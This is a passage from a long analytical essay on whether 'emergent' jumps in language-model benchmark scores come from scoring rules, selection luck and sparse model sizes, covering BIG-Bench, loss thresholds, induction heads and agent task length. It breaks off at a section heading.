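A demonstration task is one that researchers or journalists present as a headline example of a new capability. Benchmark design may exaggerate the jumps on these tasks more than on others, for two reasons. First, the features that make a task impressive may also make progress on it look sudden. Second, there is a selection effect, because people choose examples for their large jumps, and the largest measured jumps tend to be the most inflated by luck.

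The two arguments use "impressive" in different senses. One is about tasks that would impress people, such as writing a correct proof, and the other is about curves that impress them, whatever the task. Three-digit addition, the main example in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, became famous because of its curve, even though a pocket calculator can do the task. Retelling can make such a curve seem more dramatic. According to Quanta Magazine, GPT-3 could suddenly add at 13 billion parameters, but *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* cites an accuracy of only 8% on three-digit addition at that size.

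### Why an impressive task may have a sudden-looking curve

A program impresses people when it writes a long answer without a mistake, completes many steps in a row, or does something no earlier program could. Small models score near zero on long answers under exact match. In the invented family whose loss halves with every tenfold increase in size, accuracy on one-token answers rises from 45% at 1 billion parameters to 82% at 100 billion. On five-token answers, it rises from 1.8% to 37%. The gains are similar, at 37 and 35 points, but only the second looks like a new ability.

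A task with many steps behaves in much the same way if only the final result counts. Keeping only the questions that current models get wrong also matters, because it ensures that scores start at the bottom of the scale.

This argument works well for long written answers, but many demonstration tasks don't require them. Five of the eight curves in the main figure by Wei and colleagues come from classification tasks, in which the model only picks an option. They call the result on MMLU, the exam benchmark, "striking", although each of its answers is a single letter. Multiple-choice scoring can also produce a flat line and then a rise, but that has little to do with how impressive the task is, because a dull question with a tempting wrong option can keep small models at zero just as well as a hard question can.

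### Why the largest jump is usually overstated

Suppose two models answer at random on 200 tasks, each with 100 four-option questions. On each task, a model's score has a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75 / 100), or 4.3 percentage points. The difference between the two models' scores has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or 6.1 points. The largest of 200 independent draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 2.75 standard deviations above the mean. The largest apparent gain therefore averages about 17 points, even though neither model is better. The next table gives the same calculation for other numbers of tasks and questions.

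| Number of tasks | 32 questions each | 100 questions each | 1,000 questions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points | 0 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 9 points | 3 points |
| 200 | 30 points | 17 points | 5 points |

A task picked in advance will show no gain on average, but someone who looks at all 200 tasks and shows the best one will usually have a curve that looks publishable. If both models then answered new questions on that task, the average gain would be zero.

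Luck also inflates real gains, and larger measured gains tend to be inflated more. Suppose the true gains across many tasks follow a bell curve with a mean of 5 points and a standard deviation of 10, and chance adds an error with a standard deviation of 6.1. Tasks with a measured gain of 15 points then have an average true gain of about 12, and tasks with a measured gain of 40 have an average true gain of about 30, so the overstatement grows from about 3 points to about 10. With 32 questions per task, a measured gain of 40 points would correspond to an average true gain of only about 21.

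Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *MUSE* (2025), a paper on experiment design, describes it as the tendency to overestimate effects that were chosen for being large. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) applies the idea to language model rankings and points out that the bias remains even if every model takes a clean test only once, because sorting by score selects for good luck as well as ability.

*What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026) shows how large the effect can be. It re-examines SkillsBench, a benchmark that compares success rates with and without an added "skill". Across 1,202 comparisons with at least two trials per condition, the paper repeatedly sets aside one trial from each condition and uses the rest to choose comparisons where the skill seemed to do harm. In those comparisons, success fell by 56.2 percentage points on the trials used for choosing, but by only 9.9 points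 on the trials set aside, so more than four fifths of the apparent harm disappeared. The rest was probably real, since the 95% interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to 16.8. With so few trials per comparison, luck had far more influence than it would on a test with hundreds of questions.

### How many curves did people choose from?

The size of the bias depends on the number of candidates. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that BIG-Bench offers so many combinations of task, scoring rule and model family that some might look emergent by chance. They count at least 220 tasks, about 40 rules per task and about 10 families, and put the total at about a million combinations, but those factors multiply to only about 88,000.

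The slip makes little difference, because the largest chance gain grows slowly with the number of candidates. On 100-question tests, it would average about 27 points for 88,000 independent comparisons and about 30 for a million. There were actually fewer comparisons, and many overlapped. In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) gathered and filtered the benchmark's results, using only each task's preferred scoring rule. This left 313 subtasks and six model families, which make at most 1,878 curves. The largest chance gain among that many would be about 21 points.

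But luck can't explain the best-known jumps. A model with no chance of writing a correct sum scores zero on every exact-match test, so there is no lucky score to select. GPT-3's developers used 2,000 problems of each type, so the standard error of the largest model's 80.2% on three-digit addition is below 1 point. Among 200 tests as long as TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions, the largest gain from chance would be less than 7 points, but the largest Gopher model gained more than 20.

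If luck produced many of the other reported jumps, short tests should have more than their share of them. Wei and colleagues sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand and put 67 in the emergent group. Another 58 improved smoothly, 45 stayed flat, and 40 fitted none of these groups. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022), a paper that needed a clean subset of BIG-Bench, lists which tasks have fewer than 150 examples. Matching the two lists gives these figures for 127 tasks without subtasks:

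| Size of test | Tasks | Emergent | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 150 examples | 53 | 22 | 42% |
| 150 examples or more | 74 | 33 | 45% |

Short tests were no more likely than long ones to be labelled emergent. This is evidence against luck as the main source of the labels, but the check is rough. A test with 140 questions is hardly noisier than one with 160, and Wei and colleagues had already set aside some tasks because they had too few examples or looked too noisy. Luck may still have contributed heavily in individual cases, such as the 32-question test of logical arguments.

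People can also be selective about which models they look at. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes work by Sun and Wang (2025), who argue that most evidence for sharp jumps comes from a handful of flagship models. They analysed results for 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of the twelve. But a pool like this mixes models trained in very different ways. If each family jumped at a different size, the average over all of them could still rise gradually.

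### How the emergence score works

Choosing curves by eye invites disagreement. In their image experiments, Schaeffer and colleagues use BIG-Bench's periodic-elements task as an example of a published emergent ability, but Wei and colleagues list the same task as improving smoothly. A formula would at least treat every curve alike. BIG-Bench's creators proposed one, and Schaeffer and colleagues applied it to the whole benchmark:

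emergence score = sign × (highest score − lowest score) / √(median squared step)

A step is the change in score from one model to the next larger one. The sign is positive if the highest score belongs to a larger model than the lowest score does, and negative if it belongs to a smaller one. Dividing by the typical step means that a curve gets a high value when its total rise is much larger than most of its steps. Here are two invented families of six models, both of which reach 60%:

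| Scores (%) | Squared steps | Median | Emergence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 0, 2, 60 | 0, 1, 1, 4, 3,364 | 1 | 60 / √1 = 60 |
| 0, 12, 24, 36, 48, 60 | 144, 144, 144, 144, 144 | 144 | 60 / √144 = 5 |

The 58-point jump produces a very large squared step, but it is only one of five, so it doesn't affect the median.

The formula has serious weaknesses. If the first five models all score zero, the median step is zero and the emergence score is undefined, even though this is the most sudden-looking curve possible. The formula also ignores how good the best model is. In the invented family, exact match on 50-token answers rises from almost zero to only 0.7% at 1 trillion parameters, yet the emergence score is about 210. On five-token answers, exact match rises to 61%, but the emergence score is only 3.3, lower than the 4 that an even rise across five models would get.

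Another problem is that PaLM has only three sizes, so each of its curves has two steps, and the median of two numbers is their average. Scores of 0, 30 and 60 give an emergence score of 2, the highest possible with three models, while scores of 0, 0 and 60 give 1.4. The formula therefore rates the jump as less emergent than the steady climb. Of the 67 BIG-Bench tasks that Wei labelled by hand as emergent in *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, 42 first emerged in PaLM. A search that relied on high emergence scores could not have found any of those jumps in PaLM's results.

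Schaeffer and colleagues narrowed the search further by counting a curve as emergent only if its emergence score was above 100, according to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. The survey considers this cutoff too strict and suggests that values between 20 and 100 might also qualify. In its example, four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% have an emergence score of only 8.5. The six-model curve described above, which stays near zero and then leaps to 60%, would also fail. On a scale from 0 to 100%, a curve can pass only if the typical step between models is less than 1 point.

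### Do two scoring rules really account for the jumps?

With this formula, Schaeffer and colleagues found possible emergence under at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred scoring rules. They acknowledge that the emergence score only suggests emergence, so they also used the hand-labelled list, where multiple-choice accuracy and, less often, exact match accounted for more than 92% of the cases. They reason that a real ability should appear under every reasonable rule, so jumps confined to a few harsh rules probably come from the rules.

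The argument depends on how often BIG-Bench used those rules. When Ye and colleagues filtered the benchmark's results, they kept only those whose preferred rule was exact match, multiple-choice accuracy or ROUGE-L-Sum, which measures overlapping text. These three rules covered 93% of the results that remained before this step. The share for the whole benchmark may be lower, because they had already removed programmatic tasks, which use a program to run the test instead of a fixed list of questions.

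If the other 36 rules covered only 7% of results, we would expect few of them to show emergence even if the scoring rule made no difference. Out of 100 emergent cases, for example, about 7 would fall under those 36 rules, so at least 29 of the rules would have none. The finding that most rules show no emergence is therefore very weak evidence that the rules cause it.

The figure from Ye and colleagues includes ROUGE-L-Sum, so it doesn't give the share for exact match and multiple-choice accuracy alone. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* comes closer. At one stage of its filtering it had 67 tasks, all with at least 150 examples, no subtasks, and a reported score for people or for guessing. Wei and colleagues also labelled 67 tasks emergent, but that is a coincidence, and the two sets are different. Of the 67 tasks in the filtered set, 57 (85%) used multiple choice or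 exact match. Checking the filtered set against the emergent list gives:

| Scoring rule | Tasks | Emergent | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice or exact match | 57 | 29 | 51% |
| Other | 10 | 1 | 10% |

So the two rules covered 29 of the 30 emergent tasks in this set, or 97%, which is not much higher than their 85% share of all tasks. If emergence were unrelated to the rule, a split at least this favourable to Schaeffer and colleagues' argument would occur about 2% of the time.

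The comparison is more informative than the 92% alone, but it includes only ten tasks that use other scoring rules. Those tasks also differ in content from the rest, and include open conversation and translating questions into database queries, on which even the largest models did no better than chance. Only one of the ten, transliteration from the phonetic alphabet, is emergent. The link between scoring rule and emergence could therefore come partly from differences in the tasks themselves.

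Both rules also appear in other benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least some of their scores. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Exact scoring and unmeasured luck therefore affect ordinary results as well as famous ones, so it is harder to argue that they especially affect demonstrations.

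### Which kinds of task jumped?

Wei and colleagues compared types of BIG-Bench tasks, using the keywords that contributors had attached to them, and concluded that no type was clearly more emergent than the rest. If impressive tasks had the most suspicious curves, one might expect mathematics and reasoning to dominate the emergent tasks. Arithmetic and mathematics instead had relatively low shares of emergent tasks, which surprised Wei and colleagues because arithmetic was one of the earliest examples of emergence. Logical and causal reasoning did not stand out either. The highest shares were in analogical reasoning, word-sense disambiguation, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding.

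These rankings are noisy because most keywords in the chart had fewer than twenty tasks, and some had as few as five. About 39% of the tasks in the chart were emergent, so a keyword with five unrelated tasks has roughly a 30% chance of containing three or more emergent ones. With dozens of keywords, a few will have high shares of emergent tasks by chance. This is the same selection effect that exaggerates the largest jump.

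The arithmetic tasks in BIG-Bench show how selection works among individual tasks. Of the eight with "arithmetic" in their names, five improved smoothly, one stayed flat, and one emerged at 1 billion parameters, too early for any of Wei and colleagues' categories. Only the eighth, "modified arithmetic", is on the list of emergent tasks, and its curve is the first in their main figure.

That task was also easy to predict after the fact. Ye and colleagues trained a small neural network on most of the BIG-Bench results and used it to predict the rest. Versions of modified arithmetic were among the five tasks it predicted best. Across all emergent tasks, the predictions explained 94% of the variation in scores, compared with 95% for the other tasks. But a jump is far easier to predict once one model family has shown it, and the training data usually included results on the same task from other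 models, or from the same model with a different number of solved examples in the prompt. When the network was used to predict the largest PaLM model's scores without any of that model's results, it explained only 15% of the variation.

MMLU doesn't fit the simple version of the claim either. Wei's list includes 51 of its 57 subjects, all multiple-choice. From the second-largest to the largest Gopher and Chinchilla models, scores rose most in the humanities and social sciences and least in science, engineering and mathematics. The answers were equally short in every subject, so answer length can't explain the difference.

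The scarcity of mathematics may not mean much, because many of the hardest tasks had not yet begun to improve in 2022. Multi-step problems and code were among the categories with the largest shares of flat curves, and a task that no model can do has no jump to count. Scores on some of these tasks may have risen steeply once models became good enough, in which case a count made in 2022 would miss the tasks that people find most impressive.

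### How could someone test the claim?

Nobody appears to have directly tested whether benchmark design distorts impressive demonstrations more than ordinary results. Schaeffer and colleagues compared scoring rules and Wei and colleagues compared subjects, but neither group rated how impressive the tasks were. A test would need those ratings and a measure of how much each jump shrinks when the benchmark design changes.

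Researchers would start with a large set of tasks, including dull ones and ones that nobody has called emergent. Raters would read a description of each task and a few sample questions, then judge how impressed they would be if a program could do it. They must not see any scores, because a sudden jump in scores could make a task seem more impressive. New tasks would be best, since many people already know that arithmetic has been called emergent.

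The researchers would then test a model family with many closely spaced sizes and split each task's questions in half. They would find the largest step between neighbouring models on one half, then measure the step between the same two models on the other. If luck had inflated the first measurement, the second would be smaller on average.

Next, they would apply a graded score to the same outputs. Edit distance and exact match have different units, so it is better to compare the largest step as a share of the total rise. In the earlier example, the scores were 0, 0, 1, 0, 2 and 60, so one step accounted for 58 of the 60 points, or 97%. If the same models got 10%, 22%, 33%, 45%, 57% and 80% of the digits right, the largest step would be 23 of 70 points, or 33%. Most of the apparent jump would disappear, though one step would still be somewhat larger than the others.

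The last stage is to compare this shrinkage with the ratings. If it is greater for impressive tasks than for dull ones, the claim gains support. The researchers should also compare tasks with the same answer length and scoring rule. If the link disappears among those tasks, long exact answers explain it and impressiveness has no separate effect. To test the selection argument, they would need a separate record of which jumps people chose to publicize, since luck should inflate those jumps even on tasks that the raters found dull. About 85 tasks would give an 80% chance of detecting a moderate correlation of 0.3 between ratings and shrinkage.

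Fresh questions rule out luck with the original questions but not luck in training, since a model that happened to train unusually well will do well on the new questions too. The test would therefore also need several training runs at the model sizes on either side of each jump, which is affordable only for small models.

A smaller version of the test could use existing models, but only if their outputs are available. Schaeffer and colleagues could re-score LaMDA's outputs because BIG-Bench had published them, but they complain that those of other model families were not public. Even a complete test would need careful interpretation, because a graded score can hide a real change in behaviour. If a jump shrinks under graded scoring, that does not prove it was a measurement artifact, and on some tasks the jump persists.

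## Which jumps remain when the measurement is improved?

Better scoring, longer tests and closer spacing can all shrink a jump, but they do not always remove it. Critics dispute how much of the jump disappears even for arithmetic, the best-known case. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* argues that Schaeffer and colleagues overstated their result when they re-scored GPT-3's answers. Schaeffer and colleagues' edit-distance curves are still irregular at some answer lengths, and they say their formula matches the data "qualitatively" without measuring the fit. Their plot for the larger test sets has a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from 10% to 100% looks no bigger than one from 1% to 10%. By the survey's reading, accuracy on answers of three to five digits rises from under 10% in the smaller models to nearly 100% in the largest.

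The survey is right that this is a large gain, but the four models are too far apart in size to tell whether it was sudden. On the longer tests, the smaller models already scored above zero and were improving. The survey also objects to the treatment of four LaMDA tasks reported to lose their jumps under the Brier score. One of these tasks, on Swahili proverbs, had shown no jump under accuracy.

### When the loss bends too

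The loss on the correct answer has no cutoff, so it shows more clearly whether the model itself changed. On all six LaMDA tasks that Wei and colleagues examined, the loss fell as models grew to 27 billion parameters, while the score was still at chance. This supports the view that scoring rules hide gradual improvement.

But on the three tasks with written answers (arithmetic, unscrambling words and transliteration), the loss also began to fall faster at about the scale where the score took off. A power law does not produce this shape. In the invented family whose loss halves with every tenfold increase in size, the loss falls by 0.8, then 0.4, then 0.2, so the curve flattens when size is plotted on a logarithmic axis. If the loss falls faster instead, the scoring rule cannot be the whole explanation, because the loss does not depend on it.

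Transliteration is the clearest case. The model reads a sentence in the phonetic alphabet, such as "ðə ʃɪp seɪld ət dɔːn", and has to write "the ship sailed at dawn". The published curve uses BLEU, which already gives partial credit, although not evenly. If only the last of the five words is wrong, the match rates for single words, pairs, triples and runs of four are 4/5, 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2, and BLEU is 67%. If only the middle word is wrong, no run of three survives and BLEU is zero. Over a long text in which each word is right with probability q, independently of the others, the score is roughly:

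BLEU ≈ (q × q² × q³ × q⁴)^(1/4) = q^2.5

BLEU therefore behaves like exact match on an answer of two and a half words. As q rises from 0.1 to 0.3, BLEU rises from 0.3% to 5%, and as q rises from 0.5 to 0.8, it rises from 18% to 57%. This steepening could explain some of the jump in the score, but not the elbow in the loss. Wei later replied to critics that the loss on arithmetic is slightly smoother than the score, but that the loss on transliteration has a large kink that breaks the trend and would have been hard to predict.

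Jumps also persisted under other partial-credit rules, though that check covered a slightly different set of three tasks. Wei and colleagues left out unscrambling because credit for matching words makes no sense when the answer is a single word.

The elbows are good evidence that LaMDA itself changed, but they come from one model family with one training run at each size. The fivefold gap in training compute just below the 68-billion-parameter model may also make them look more abrupt than they are. The three tasks are not independent confirmations, because the same models produced all three curves, and an unusually good run at 68 billion parameters could have produced all three elbows.

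The other three tasks were multiple-choice, where the improving loss is weaker evidence of hidden progress than it seems. Loss, like the Brier score, can improve just because a model becomes less confident. Wei and colleagues found that as LaMDA models grew, they gave fewer extreme probabilities, so the average log-likelihoods of right and wrong options increased together, separating only at the scale where accuracy rose. On these tasks, the models may have become less confident while accuracy was flat, and only later learned which option was right.

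### A threshold in the training loss

Du and colleagues found a similar pattern when they plotted scores against pretraining loss, the average loss on the training text, instead of model size. They trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on the same mix of English and Chinese text, for 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and measured its loss and its scores on twelve benchmarks.

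When Du and colleagues plotted scores against loss, the three models' points fell on the same curve. A small model trained for a long time and a larger one trained briefly scored about the same if they had the same loss. When scores were plotted against compute instead, the points did not line up on most of the benchmarks.

On eight of the twelve benchmarks, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, they were no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then they rose. Those four were MMLU, C-Eval (a similar set of exam questions in Chinese), GSM8K (school mathematics problems), and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

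A threshold in loss implies a threshold in size. Du and colleagues use a standard formula for models trained on the same amount of text:

loss(N) = L∞ + (N₀ / N)^α

L∞ is the part of the loss that no increase in size removes, and N₀ and α are positive constants. If an ability appears once the loss falls to η, the smallest model that has it is:

N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

Suppose L∞ is 1.7, and the rest of the loss is 1.0 at 1 billion parameters and halves with every tenfold increase in size. The loss is then 2.7 at 1 billion parameters, 2.2 at 10 billion and 1.95 at 100 billion, so an ability with a threshold of 2.2 appears at 10 billion. With more or better training text, a smaller model could reach the same loss. Consistent with this, Meta's LLaMA-13B outscored the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU after training on more tokens and better-filtered text.

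Du and colleagues still found a threshold on MMLU and C-Eval when they replaced accuracy with either the probability of the correct choice or the Brier score, as long as improvements short of the guessing level are not counted. A short test can't explain the flat line either, because MMLU has 14,042 questions, which gives a score of 25% a standard error of less than 0.4 percentage points.

The survey describes an abrupt improvement after the threshold, but Du and colleagues write that performance "gradually climbs". Their curves change direction at 2.2, so a forecaster who extrapolated from the flat part would miss the improvement. The change in direction does not mean that models acquire the whole ability at once.

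Each pair of tests is also open to a different objection. MMLU and C-Eval are multiple-choice, so part of the flat stretch may come from models' trouble answering by letter, although scores on RACE, which has a similar format, rose from the start. GSM8K doesn't use answer letters, but Du and colleagues scored it only by exact match on the final answer, and a model may have to get every step of its written solution right to reach that answer. It would be a surprising coincidence, though, for all four thresholds to fall near 2.2 if the causes were separate.

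The threshold is difficult to check in other models. Its value of 2.2 depends on the training text and on how the tokenizer splits that text, so it does not carry over to other model families. The largest Pythia model never beat guessing on MMLU or GSM8K, and Meta did not release the copies saved during LLaMA's training, which a check would require.

### Sudden changes under a smooth average

Schaeffer and colleagues start their derivation from a loss that falls smoothly. This is reasonable for language models in general, but a smooth average can combine many sudden changes. Suppose a model learns 100 skills, common ones early and rare ones late, and its loss drops by 0.01 the moment it learns each one. Its total loss would seem to fall smoothly by 1.0, although it learned every skill suddenly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the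 inner workings of AI models, describes a theory of this kind that Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023.

Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) looked for such moments in real training data. Barez and colleagues explain that the method, POLCA, splits the changes in the loss on each example along the main directions in which the model's parameters move during training. It then groups examples whose losses follow similar paths. The groups corresponded to concepts that the model learned abruptly at identifiable points, with nothing unusual in the average loss. Because the method uses the loss itself, a pass mark could not have created these abrupt changes. A smooth average loss is therefore poor evidence that every skill improved smoothly.

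Averages can also hide movement in test scores. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling*, Wu and Lo sorted the questions in each benchmark by difficulty and drew a separate curve for each group. On hard questions, scores fell as models grew and then rose. On easy questions, they rose, dipped and rose again. Here is an invented example with equal numbers of easy and hard questions:

| Model | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average |
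|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| Second | 38% | 12% | 25% |
| Third | 33% | 17% | 25% |
| Largest | 60% | 30% | 45% |

Between the first two models, one group rose by 8 points and the other fell by 8, but someone who saw only the last column would conclude that nothing changed until the largest model.

Exact match cannot make a steady improvement look like a fall, because the chance of getting all L tokens right, p^L, rises whenever the per-token accuracy p does. For that reason, Wei treats curves that fall and then spike as some of the best examples of emergence, and doubts that a different metric could make them smooth or predictable. Multiple-choice accuracy, however, can fall while a model improves, because it also depends on the wrong options. A model that has just learned that Sydney is Australia's best-known city may pick it when asked for the capital, and so do worse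 on that question than a model that guesses.

Wu and Lo's forecasts also suggest that these curves are more predictable than Wei expected. They fitted separate curves to smaller models' results on easy and hard questions, then combined the curves to forecast the rise. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* reports that this beat the usual S-shaped fit on MMLU, arithmetic and questions in Persian. The survey warns that the method needs earlier results to sort questions by difficulty, and that Wu and Lo mainly studied multiple-choice tests. Their work supports a real change in behaviour, but the flat line before the jump comes largely from averaging the easy and hard questions together.

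### One training run or several model sizes?

Kangaslahti and colleagues followed a model as it trained, whereas a scaling curve compares finished models of different sizes. Most of the evidence for Du and colleagues' threshold also comes from models partway through training. Du's team trained another 28 models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, but these scored close to chance on the four tests with a threshold. The rise appears only in copies saved during three training runs.

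A sudden change during training may not appear on a scaling curve. The best-documented example is the formation of induction heads, parts of a transformer that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. After reading A B C A B, they help the model predict C. Olsson and colleagues (2022), reviewed by Barez and colleagues, measured how much a model gains from earlier text by comparing its loss on the 500th token of a passage with its loss on the 50th. This gain rose sharply between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, while induction heads were forming, but the overall loss showed only a small bump. When the researchers changed the model's design so that a single layer could form induction heads, one-layer models gained an ability to use earlier text that they otherwise never develop.

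This is strong evidence of a sudden change in the model, since it comes from a graded measure and an experiment that tested the cause. But if every model in a family forms induction heads by 5 billion tokens and trains on 300 billion, all the finished models have them, so a plot of ability against size would show no jump.

Evidence from very small models is weaker. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespearean text one character at a time. They tracked the length and variety of the words it produced and how many were real. These measures changed together at a distinct point early in training, when fragments gave way to coherent words, but the loss curves showed no such point.

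Hong and Hong argue that their measures are continuous and do not depend on arbitrary cutoffs. But a count of correct words is all-or-nothing, because one wrong letter usually makes the whole word wrong. Exact-match scoring would produce a jump in correct words alongside a smooth loss. Average word length avoids this problem, so the result still has some support, but it is weak evidence about large models.

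For jumps across model sizes, the most relevant experiment in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* is by Gu and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind OLMES. They mixed made-up biographies into ordinary web text and measured how many of the facts a model learned. Below a certain model size, or a certain share of biographies in the mix, models learned almost none, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above that threshold, the number of facts learned rose sharply. The jump also appeared in the loss on held-out text, so the scoring rule did not create it.

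Their explanation is that a model has limited capacity and, in effect, spends it where it reduces the loss most. If the loss on web text falls with model size M as A × M^(−α) plus a constant, a little extra capacity reduces that loss by an amount proportional to M^(−α−1). A rare fact is worth storing only if storing it reduces the loss by more. The lowest frequency at which a fact is worth learning is therefore:

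threshold frequency ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

If α is 0.3, a model ten times as large can learn facts that are about 20 times as rare. As models grow smoothly, a whole class of equally rare facts can therefore become worth storing at the same size. Real text contains facts of every frequency, which would spread the change out over many sizes. This threshold effect and the accelerated emergence that Hu and colleagues found under very fine measurement make sudden gains across sizes plausible, but neither experiment shows how common they are on ordinary benchmarks.

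Even a real leap in behaviour can have a gradual cause. In what is called grokking, some small networks memorize their training sums, fail on new ones for a long time, and then quickly learn to solve them. According to Barez and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that the circuit for the general method grows slowly during the plateau. Accuracy on new sums leaps only when that circuit replaces memorization. Barez and colleagues conclude that scoring rules explain some reported jumps but not all, and that nobody yet knows which of the others reflect changes in the model's internal mechanisms.

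### Is in-context learning the ability that emerged?

Many separate jumps could come from in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from solved examples in the prompt. Most of the tests in the emergence debate provide such examples. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested four model families on 22 tasks to separate this ability from others. They found that without the examples, the models did only slightly better than guessing on all but two tasks. One exception tested knowledge of Hinduism, which relies on memory, and the other tested the grammar of nonsense words. They concluded that the models had become better at using examples and had not acquired many new kinds of reasoning.

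An experiment by Elhady and colleagues (2025), which the survey also describes, adds further support. They took Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model trained mainly on English, and trained one version further on Basque alone and another on Basque with 20% English. The two versions ended up almost equally good at predicting Basque text, but only the mixed version improved on multiple-choice questions, gaining eight points between training steps 2,000 and 4,000. The Basque-only version had lost most of its in-context learning ability within the first 2,000 steps.

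This result also limits Du and colleagues' claim that loss predicts ability. They compared models trained on one fixed mix of text, and the rule did not hold when the mix changed. The drop in the Basque-only version also fits the familiar pattern of a gradual change appearing late in the accuracy score. The model's ability to tell right options from wrong ones began to fade immediately, but the gap became large enough to change its answers only at about step 3,000.

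In-context learning could explain why scores on unrelated tasks jump at similar model sizes, but whether those jumps are sudden depends on how in-context learning itself improves with size. Solved examples also show the model what form the answer should take, so part of the gain may come from getting the format right. The survey questions whether the findings of Lu and colleagues still apply, since later models do far better on reasoning tests, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet scoring 96.4% on GSM8K. However, these later scores do not explain why GPT-3's scores jumped.

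### A nearly correct sum is still wrong

Some defenders of emergence accept that graded scores are smoother but say that this doesn't matter. Wei gives the example of asking a chatbot for 15 + 23. An answer of 37 is closer to the correct 38 than −2.591 is, but he argues that giving it partial credit would be arbitrary and would not help anyone who needs the sum. He adds that because researchers build models to do well on benchmarks, benchmarks should score the behaviour people want.

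This is a good argument for reporting the strict score, but it supports the claim that the jump is important, not that it is unpredictable. Whether an aeroplane can take off matters a great deal, but its speed rises steadily along the runway, and the pilot knows in advance when it will be fast enough. Similarly, if the chance of getting each token right improves smoothly and the p^L formula holds, a forecaster can calculate when the exact-match score will rise sharply.

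Wei draws the same distinction, writing that a smooth measure would be "very significant" if it could predict the strict one, but that he had seen no substantial evidence that any could. Hu and colleagues partly address this, since their forecasts of programming scores worked for scores of up to 6%.

The argument is stronger when a gradual improvement changes what people should do. Wei and colleagues report that chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, beat direct answering on mathematical word problems only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters. They count such a technique as emergent. The reversal is real, but no step of the reasoning has to improve suddenly. Suppose direct answers are right 5% of the time at every size, and a written solution needs five correct steps. In the invented family, with one token standing for each step,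 the written solution succeeds 1.8% of the time at 1 billion parameters and 37% at 100 billion. Somewhere between those sizes, the best advice to users changes from asking for a direct answer to asking for written reasoning first.

A model also doesn't necessarily become useful at the point where its score jumps. The largest GPT-3 model got 80.2% of three-digit additions right, which looks impressive next to the smaller models' scores. But if errors are independent, a bookkeeper who gave it 20 such sums would have about a 1% chance of getting 20 correct answers. For a 90% chance, the model would need to get 99.5% of individual sums right. A rough translation, by contrast, can be useful even with several words wrong, so a model can become useful for translation long before its score on a strict metric starts to rise.

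## Do tests of AI agents on long tasks show the same effect?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out its decisions. The model writes a command or chooses where to click, the software does it and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the agent finishes or hits a limit. The p^L formula for exact match carries over to agents, with steps in place of tokens. If each of n steps succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, and one failure ruins the task, then:

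P(task succeeds) = q^n

If a single mistake fails the task, an agent with a 90% chance of getting each step right finishes about 4% of 30-step tasks, and one with a 99% chance finishes about 74%. But agents can often notice a mistake and go back, so we have to check whether this calculation applies to each test.

### How small gains per step lengthen tasks

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula to ask how long a task can get before the success rate falls to some level s:

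H = ln(s) / ln(q)

For a success rate of 50%, the task length H is about 7 steps when the per-step accuracy q is 0.90, 69 steps when it is 0.99 and 693 steps when it is 0.999. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the score on a test of single steps by less than one percentage point, so progress seems to be leveling off even though the agent can now do tasks ten times as long. A long test can exaggerate the same improvement.

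To measure this without testing knowledge or planning, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. Each turn, they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. Larger models went longer without a mistake, although their first-turn scores were about the same.

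The models' accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on, so q was not constant. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors the record contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. Larger models handled long records better, but errors in the record still made them less accurate. Errors did not have this effect on Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering. For the other models, part of the drop on long tasks is a real change in behaviour that the q^n formula leaves out.

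In a last test, models had to add up many numbers in a single turn. The longest sum they got right at least 80% of the time had 2,176 numbers for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would make one error in about 9,750 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet one in about 1,940. They would score 99.99% and 99.95%, respectively, on a single-step test.

### A test with 32 steps

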